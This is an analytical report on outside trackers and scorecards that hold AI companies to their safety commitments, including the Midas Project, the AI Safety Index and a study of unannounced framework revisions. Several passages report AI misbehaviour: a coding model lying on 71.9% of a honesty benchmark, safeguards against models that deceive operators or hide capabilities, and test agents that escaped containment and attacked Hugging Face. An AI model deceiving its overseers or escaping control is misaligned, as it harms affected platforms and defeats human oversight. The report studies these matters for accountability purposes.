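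One reader of the post asked why the group had not targeted the companies that train the largest models. Johnston replied that Cognition was too small to ignore a campaign, and that the group would build up to larger targets. Another reader couldn't find who ran or funded the project on its website, and wrote that, for all a visitor could tell, the group might be a competitor of the company it was attacking. Johnston answered that annual filings would disclose the group's finances and leadership, and that contributors deserved some privacy because the work might make "powerful enemies". This answered only part of the question, since the public filings of US charities usually leave out donors' names.

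Most people who take part in the campaigns are still unpaid volunteers, according to The Midas Project's homepage, and the group lives on donations.

### The Seoul pledge and its tracker

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, making their promises to the British and South Korean governments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks under those thresholds.

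On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the British government added more signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The page's update note refers to "additional organisations" without naming them, so a reader needs an older copy of the list to find out which companies joined late.

The Midas Project divided the pledge into five components for its Seoul Tracker and gave each company a letter grade. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component. Six got an F, and the top grade was Anthropic's B-. The group credited several companies, including OpenAI and Google, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

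The companies that had published frameworks lost marks largely for vagueness. Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on other companies adopting similar ones, which is hard to reconcile with an unconditional pledge to two governments.

The count of ten is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check whether a company has published thresholds, while a B- depends on how the grader weighs one weakness against another. When the tracker launched, its author called the grades one opinionated take and asked readers not to take them too seriously, but the press release did not include that warning.

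The results also went out of date quickly. xAI, for example, had published only a draft by the deadline but released a fuller framework in August 2025. Even so, METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline for the original sixteen.

### The Watchtower

The Seoul Tracker graded companies against a single deadline. The Midas Project's other tracker, the Watchtower, is a running log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of alleged violations. In March 2025, for instance, the group noticed that Anthropic had taken down, without announcing it, a web page listing the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House in 2023. Comparing versions of the site could establish the removal, but only Anthropic could say whether it had also dropped the commitments. The company told TechCrunch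 that it still stood by them and would add a section showing where its work matched them.

Gallagher summarises the main findings of the following year in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project's newsletter, Model Republic. The article groups companies by whether they evaded their rules, ignored them or changed them. Anthropic is the only company in the third group, because it dropped its promise to pause from version 3.0 of its safety policy and wrote a thinner document to satisfy California's law. A later section covers both changes.

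In most write-ups, the Midas Project quotes a rule from the company's framework and compares it with what the company published about a particular release. It then gives the company's explanation and explains why it accepts or rejects that account. Almost all the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, so a reader who distrusts the group can check most of it.

The Watchtower puts edits and alleged violations on the same dashboard. Alleging a violation requires arguing about what a rule means and whether it applied, and the three disputes from 2025 and 2026 were about those questions.

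### OpenAI and the wording of a safeguard

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that this was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating brings extra requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, points out that these include safeguards against misalignment only in the cybersecurity category. Such safeguards protect against a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. It noted that OpenAI conceded on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not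 appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the system card that the safeguards applied only where high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI had concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts that the model lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

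The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity, as did two other outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler.

I think the group has the stronger argument about procedure. OpenAI introduced the condition in a document about one model, when that condition determined whether the model could be released without the safeguards. Anyone comparing versions of the Preparedness Framework would have found no change, because OpenAI had changed the rule's meaning in a different document. It is harder to say whether the company broke the rule, because that depends on how a court would read the original text and on a capability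 that OpenAI says nobody can yet measure well.

A company that judges its own models has a reason to find them less capable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. OpenAI may not have made any either, but outsiders can judge that only from its own statements and proxy tests.

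### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Longer reasoning would account for part of the gap. Google had committed in its Frontier Safety Framework to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

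The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published safety evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety tests and that the results supported the launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card, seven days after the update. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on the new model from the start, and that people had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

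The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. The inference also matters less than it seems, because Google's rule, as quoted, depends on what an update can do, not on which model underlies it. Google's first answer would therefore not have addressed the rule even if it was accurate. Its second answer, if true, may have satisfied the rule, because a promise to evaluate doesn't require publishing the results. The Midas Project could show that no new results were public but not that Google had skipped the tests, and nothing Google released at the time would have let anyone check.

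### xAI's 50% limit on lying

In August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, xAI published a framework with a rule that needed almost no interpretation. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to state things they do not believe.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project answered that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own, as coding agents do. xAI's reading of its own rule was also weak, because the public cannot know which models the limit covers if the company mentions an exemption only after a model has failed.

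xAI then released Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score just inside the limit. Gallagher reports this as an "honesty rate" of 49%, but the comparison with the threshold makes sense only if 49% is the rate of lying. It is a small slip in an otherwise careful account, and a company looking for a reason to dismiss the tracker would be glad to find it.

In June 2026 xAI published a version of its framework without the 50% figure. The dispute over that figure was the easiest of the three for the Midas Project to document, because xAI had written down a number and then exceeded it. Without the number, a similar case would be much harder to document. A company with vague thresholds never runs this risk, so a tracker that reports only broken promises can end up punishing companies that make precise ones. A tracker would reduce this problem by also recording the removal of a precise limit as a weakening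 of the commitment.

### The missing risk tiers

California's SB 53 had been in force for just over a month when the Midas Project made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, so the dispute could have become the law's first test. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The group's next allegation relied less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with the law. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model on four kinds of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with specific safeguards for each tier.

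OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any category. On 14 September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the same law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

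OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as explaining how its existing practices met particular legal requirements.

This answer has two weaknesses. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no category for loss of control, so an assessment under it would leave one of the four promised categories empty. The framework also sets a much higher threshold for harm than California's law, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms.

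OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. That defence would conflict with another part of the law, which requires large developers to include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment in the report they publish with each model, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. If a court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

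California has since opened an investigation into OpenAI over a different matter. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), adding that the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws.

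On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The opening account in the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns containment and monitoring during testing and does not mention risk tiers. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

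The state makes one charge that resembles the Midas Project's, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Its evidence includes OpenAI's disclosure to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which no outside tracker could have found by comparing published documents. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), even the state says it has struggled to get more, and it accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

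### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A year earlier, OpenAI had itself issued subpoenas. The Midas Project had spent much of 2025 opposing the company's plan to restructure, which would loosen its nonprofit parent's control. It published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documented concerns about the company's leadership and governance, and helped to organise an open letter with seven questions about the plan. The Midas Project says more than 10,000 people signed the letter, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees.

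Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, was suing to stop the same restructuring. In that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including Encode and the Midas Project. Johnston made the Midas Project's subpoena public in October 2025. It covered the group's funding and its documents about OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said that complying in full would have meant handing over a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

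OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of the lawsuit. He said that several organisations had publicly opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Johnston said that the Midas Project had no money from Musk and that OpenAI could simply have asked.

Asking about funding was fair, and a reader had asked Johnston a similar question in 2024. The demand for contacts went much further. People inside AI companies are among the few who can tell a tracker whether a company has kept its promises, and they will be slower to talk if the company might obtain the tracker's messages.

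Johnston also said that insurers refused to cover the group because of the subpoena. Insurance is nearly essential for an organisation that publicly accuses wealthy companies of breaking the law, since defending even a baseless libel suit can cost more than a small nonprofit has. The group still made both of its SB 53 allegations in the following year, but the episode showed how a company can do serious harm to a tracker without disputing any of its findings.

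### Monitoring and campaigning in one organisation

The campaigning has helped the Midas Project's findings reach people who can act on them. Fortune covered both SB 53 allegations and asked the Attorney General's office for comment after the first. In 2024 Johnston expected the pressure on AI companies to come from customers, as it had with eggs. A commenter on the launch post doubted this and thought the companies would worry more about employees and regulators. The commenter's view has looked more accurate since January 2026, because the state can now penalize a company for breaking its own framework.

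The same publicity can overstate the evidence. On the day of the February story, Fortune changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher in the text. The Midas Project had not written the headline, but any tracker that takes its findings to the press runs this risk. Sending the company's full reply with each allegation would reduce it.

Johnston's seat on the board of PauseAI, disclosed in the launch post, gives critics more grounds to allege bias. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI models. A company accused of weakening its framework could say that its accuser wants it to stop work altogether, much as an agency criticized by EDGI can point to the values check that EDGI applies to its reports.

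The Midas Project's motives hardly matter where it quotes a rule and a result, such as xAI's old rule and the number 71.9, because readers can look up both. Its motives matter more for the Seoul Tracker's grades and for the choice of what to investigate. Gallagher's article covers only failures, with no example of a company that strengthened a commitment or kept an inconvenient one. That may be a fair picture of the year, but to know, readers would need a log of every change, including those that strengthened commitments.

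## Scorecards: grading AI companies against their promises

The Midas Project picks the cases it investigates, so its reports cannot show how companies compare. A scorecard grades every company it covers against the same criteria, including companies nobody has complained about. An unfunded researcher, a university team and an advocacy nonprofit have each published a scorecard for AI companies. All three had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to disclose.

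### AI Lab Watch

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored leading AI developers on how well they guarded against extreme risks. He had no funding or organisation behind the project. He grouped the criteria under headings such as risk assessment, security and internal governance, weighted some criteria more heavily than others, and calculated a percentage score for each company.

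Readers soon disputed the criteria. Some objected that companies lost points for letting anyone download their models, when it was far from clear that this did harm with the models of the time. One thought the points mostly reflected the worry that AI systems might escape human control, although the site's stated scope was extreme risks in general. The same reader complained that companies could earn points for voluntary commitments, which they can easily break.

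Stein-Perlman listed the companies' commitments on a separate page that did not affect the scores. In the AI Lab Watch post announcing the list, Stein-Perlman called it the site's best resource and planned to keep it up to date. Stein-Perlman also argued that when a safety measure is costly and achieves little unless every leading developer adopts it, a developer should commit to adopting it if the others do, and explain what assurance it would need from them.

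A year after the scorecard launched, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) introduced a replacement rewritten from scratch. Readers could click on any score to see the material behind it. But Stein-Perlman did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the numbers were then so prominent, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, and one of the site's designers added that they helped people find the parts worth reading. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and got no answer.

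By then Stein-Perlman was also building a second site, which analysed the tests that companies run for dangerous capabilities. An AI Lab Watch newsletter post described it as almost the only analysis of its kind. Both sites stopped being updated within months. The second was last updated on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Stein-Perlman's forum profile now lists AI Lab Watch as past work and researching donation opportunities as the current occupation, without giving a reason for the change.

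The institute's AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a successor. It took over AI Lab Watch's record of companies' published safety research, then added newer work and companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered. It did not continue the list of commitments.

### Checking the White House pledges

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on product safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) tries to establish which of the sixteen kept the commitments.

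The pledges did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the team divided the text into 30 indicators, each tied to a specific passage, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. For the seventh pledge, for example, the team scored separately whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

The team accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They considered this fairer to the companies, since each one controls what it publishes and therefore its own score. To find the evidence, the researchers collected each company's main documents, then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about every company and indicator, and checked the pages it found.

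Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Roughly half of the final scores were 1s, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which suggests that the pledges left a lot of room for interpretation. The whole team discussed the disagreements and published every final score with a reason and a source.

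OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22 and Apple 4. The average across all companies was 53.3%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Forum membership could earn a company points on two indicators about sharing information, which explains part of the gap, at most seven of the 34 percentage points.

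A pledge to label AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace them had the highest average score, 92.2%. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks by default, which accounted for four of Anthropic's 24 points. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which scored 0% in the lower average and 100% in the higher one. The overall average of 53.3% works out only with the 100% score. Third-party reporting, which mainly means paying outsiders who find flaws, had the second-lowest average, 34.4%, and eight companies scored 0% on it.

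### Anthropic's score on model weights

The pledge on model weights produced three indicators. The first is whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment. Anthropic got the point because it had described several measures, including controls that require two people to approve an action. The second is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic got this point too, because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one.

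The third is whether the company limits weight access to staff who need it for their jobs. Anthropic's policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that the company used them to restrict access to the weights, so the researchers gave Anthropic a 0. It therefore scored two out of three, or 67%, the same as OpenAI and Microsoft.

Anthropic would score 0 on this item whether too many of its staff could reach the weights or it restricted access properly but didn't say so in its policy. Its two successes are also uncertain, because the researchers accepted the company's own description of its security. If Anthropic had deleted the line about insider threats from its policy, its overall score would have fallen to 33% even if it guarded the weights in the same way.

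Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. They answer that at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the three points, so others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker. That seems right for a bare statement that an insider-threat programme exists, but a detailed description might help an attacker.

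High scores can mislead as well. Where a pledge was vague, the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if the company also did something that undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about companies' claims of compliance. Meta said it had kept the information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information shared beyond what was public.

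The researchers describe their study as a one-off. Its scores cover practices and models from the end of 2024, which most of these companies have since replaced. A tracker could reuse the rubric, but it would have to repeat the search for evidence.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since 2024. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. It was still the latest edition on the institute's home page in early December 2026.

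The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades, and kept the individual grades confidential.

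Anthropic came first with a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage, but the C in its table fits the scale, where a C+ is worth 2.3.

The finding most relevant to tracking commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute argued that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

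A conditional promise binds a company a little if it had promised nothing before, but adding a condition to an absolute promise gives the company a way out. The reviewers' criticism therefore need not conflict with Stein-Perlman's case for conditional promises. Outsiders also have to be able to check the condition. The institute points out that the companies' recent calls for a coordinated pause do not define what would trigger or end it, or who would decide.

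### Comparing one edition with the next

The Future of Life Institute presents its AI Safety Index as a way to follow companies over time, and keeps most of the indicators from one edition to the next. Anthropic's overall score hardly changed between the July edition and the December one, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), but its grade in every domain changed.

| Domain | Indicators, December 2025 | Indicators, July 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
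|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 6 | B | C+ |
| Current harms | 7 | 9 | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4 | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4 | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4 | B- | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | 10 | A- | B+ |
| Overall | 35 | 37 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |

The grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose in the same edition that criticised the company for removing its promise to pause. The grade for Meta's framework also rose, from D+ to C-, although Meta was another of the four companies that had retreated. The reviewers may have had good reasons, since they praised the detail in Anthropic's framework and its provisions for outside review, and those gains could outweigh one lost promise. But a single grade for a whole document can rise even when its most important commitment is removed, so a reader who followed only the grades would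 conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

The current harms grades are harder to compare because the institute added two indicators in July, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use of AI. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B-, but some reviewers criticised its military work, so the grade might have risen further under the old criteria. Nobody outside the panel can check this, because the reviewers graded whole domains and chose their own weights.

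Grades can be hard to compare between editions even when the indicators stay the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment, although both editions used the same six indicators. The companies may have assessed their newest models less thoroughly, or the reviewers may have become stricter. Two of the eight December reviewers had left, and one new reviewer had joined.

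Letter grades also exaggerate small changes in score. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. If five reviewers graded each domain, three could have caused that drop by each lowering one domain grade by one step, such as from B to B-. The institute could measure how much a change of reviewers affects the scores by asking the new reviewers to regrade some of the old evidence without seeing the earlier grades.

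The last three editions used 33, 35 and 37 indicators, graded seven, eight and nine companies, and had six, eight and seven reviewers. The Future of Life Institute gave its top company 2.64 in July 2025, so the best score has barely changed throughout. This could mean that the best company has not improved, or that the reviewers' expectations rose as it improved.

Other indexes change in similar ways. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an academic ranking of how much AI companies disclose, uses new indicators, a different way of gathering evidence and a wider set of companies than the previous edition. The update was reasonable because criteria that suited the AI industry in 2024 go out of date, but it means that a change in a company's score between editions reflects changes in both the company's conduct and the test.

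### Mistral's objection and the institute's campaigns

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the Index penalises companies that release their models openly. It argued that its customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine models that anyone can download. Readers made a similar complaint about AI Lab Watch in 2024.

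The objection has some force for indicators such as whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, since a developer can't do much about that once people have the model on their own computers. It doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, which covers company structure and whistleblower protection, or its F for safety frameworks. Mistral signed the Seoul pledge to publish a framework, and a company that releases its models openly can still write one.

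The Future of Life Institute's campaigning is a more general problem. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation and announced it in the same news section as *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, its press release on the December results. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it would be safe, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's policy. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

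The Future of Life Institute describes its reviewers as independent and chose them partly for having no conflicts of interest. Axios noted that several of them share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed alongside the Midas Project in 2025. Because individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell whether Revanur graded OpenAI or how much her grade affected its average. Another reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the institute published with the results. None of this shows that the grades are wrong, but publishing each reviewer's grades, even without names, would let readers see whether a few people had pulled a company's average up or down.

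The Future of Life Institute hopes the Index will create reputational pressure, according to its two-page summary. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half of them had answered. Participation has grown since the first editions, but not in the latest one. Five of eight companies replied for the December 2025 edition and five of nine for July 2026, when Meta replied and xAI, which had replied before, did not.

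The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. The survey helps with the first problem by letting companies describe practices they have not published, but it does not check whether the official reports are true.

### A list without grades

METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks, also keeps a public catalogue of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists each framework by company, with its publication and latest update dates, and names the companies that signed the Seoul pledge but have not published a framework. METR does not score the frameworks and warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents.

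An archived copy of the catalogue from December 2025 listed six signatories that had published nothing that qualified: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). METR listed IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

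Even an ungraded list therefore needs some judgement about what counts as a framework. But METR makes that judgement only once for each document, and a reader who disagrees can open the document and check. Letter grades like those in the Seoul Tracker are much harder to check.

The catalogue is less useful for judging quality. A framework that requires a company to halt development at a measurable threshold gets the same kind of entry as one full of vague intentions. A company that weakens its framework stays on the list with a newer date, and readers have to find the older version and compare the two to see what changed.

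## Silent Revision: measuring unannounced changes in safety frameworks

METR leaves readers to compare old and new frameworks themselves. In September 2026, Zhu published a comparison covering every developer that had revised its framework. The Midas Project's Watchtower had already logged unannounced edits, but nobody had counted what share of the changes developers leave out of their own accounts of their revisions, which Zhu calls the silent revision rate.

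### The corpus

Zhu's corpus lists 52 documents. Forty-three are safety frameworks, and nine are companion documents, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Zhu used to check whether commitments removed from a framework had moved elsewhere. Each entry gives the document's date, source and, where Zhu has the file, a SHA-256 hash. Zhu obtained 35 files from the developers and 14 from the Internet Archive, but could not retrieve the other three, which are the early versions of Anthropic's compliance document. Zhu left out system cards because each reports on a particular model at a particular time.

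Five of the twelve developers had published only one version, so there was nothing to compare. The other seven had made nineteen revisions in total. Anthropic had published nine versions, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver two each. Zhu traced twelve of the revisions commitment by commitment. Five of the remaining seven were left out because Anthropic had published redlines for them, which show every change.

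### How Zhu coded a change

For each commitment in the older version, a coder looks for a counterpart in the newer version and records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. Commitments that appear only in the newer version count as added. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu's rule is to code it as weakened and flag it. The twelve revisions produced 710 coded rows.

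For each material change, the coder then reads only what the developer published about the revision and asks whether a reader would learn from it that this commitment had changed in this direction. Meta's older framework barred external release of a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The new one allows release if there is strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk. Meta states in its changelog that the measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu codes the change as announced.

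Microsoft once promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog entry for this change is "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the schedule changed but not that Microsoft halved the minimum frequency, and Zhu codes the change as partially announced.

OpenAI's changelog for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework has twelve items, none of which mentions that the company dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The remaining clause on third-party evaluation leaves the decision to OpenAI. Zhu codes this change as silent.

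DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research lost its "2x" figure and its baseline years. The change counts as partially announced because the company had written that it "sharpened" its capability levels. Version 2.0 also covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" to do so, a difference Zhu's notes do not discuss. Under the new wording, a model with the ability would not meet the threshold until somebody had used it that way. This makes Zhu's classification of the change as a weakening easier to accept, though it would be open to argument if DeepMind had only changed the baseline.

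### Two rates from the same changes

Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways, which differ in how they treat partial announcements:

```
strict rate  = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes
lenient rate = silent / all material changes
```

For eight of the twelve revisions, the developer published some account of its changes. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 unannounced. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the fully unannounced changes, is 30% (118 of 392). The largest revision in the group is Anthropic's rewrite from version 2.2 to 3.0, which contains 86 material changes. Anthropic partially announced 31 of them and left 27 unannounced, for a strict rate of 67% and a lenient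 rate of 31%.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
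| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Both rates depend on how finely the coder divides a document. If a developer rewrites a section and announces it with one vague line, a coder who counts three commitments in the section records three incomplete announcements instead of one. Zhu therefore recalculated the rates by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. On that generous basis, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

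xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so its 88 material changes are in neither rate. Zhu defines silence as an omission from an account, and without an account there is nothing to measure. But someone who relies on xAI's announcements learns even less than someone who relies on Microsoft's. Counting xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% (340 of 480) and the lenient rate to 43% (206 of 480). Anyone who ranked companies by the published rate would have to add xAI back in, or the company that explained nothing would escape the ranking.

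### Longer accounts and redlines

Itemised changelogs did slightly better than narrative announcements. Their strict rate of unannounced changes was 61%, against 70% for narrative announcements. Three of the eight revisions had narrative announcements. Of the 56 ways to assign that label to three revisions, 13% give a gap at least as wide, so the difference could easily be chance.

Zhu gives more weight to the number of items a developer lists. The strict rate tends to fall as that number rises, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean the two rankings are exact opposites). The correlation with the account's length in words is only −0.24. With only eight revisions, neither figure is very reliable. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes, which better measures how detailed a changelog is, the correlation shrank to −0.13. The individual examples provide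 stronger support for detailed changelogs. DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had six items in 358 words and the lowest strict rate of the eight. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to 14,274 words, by Zhu's count, and left two-thirds of the changes unannounced or only partly announced.

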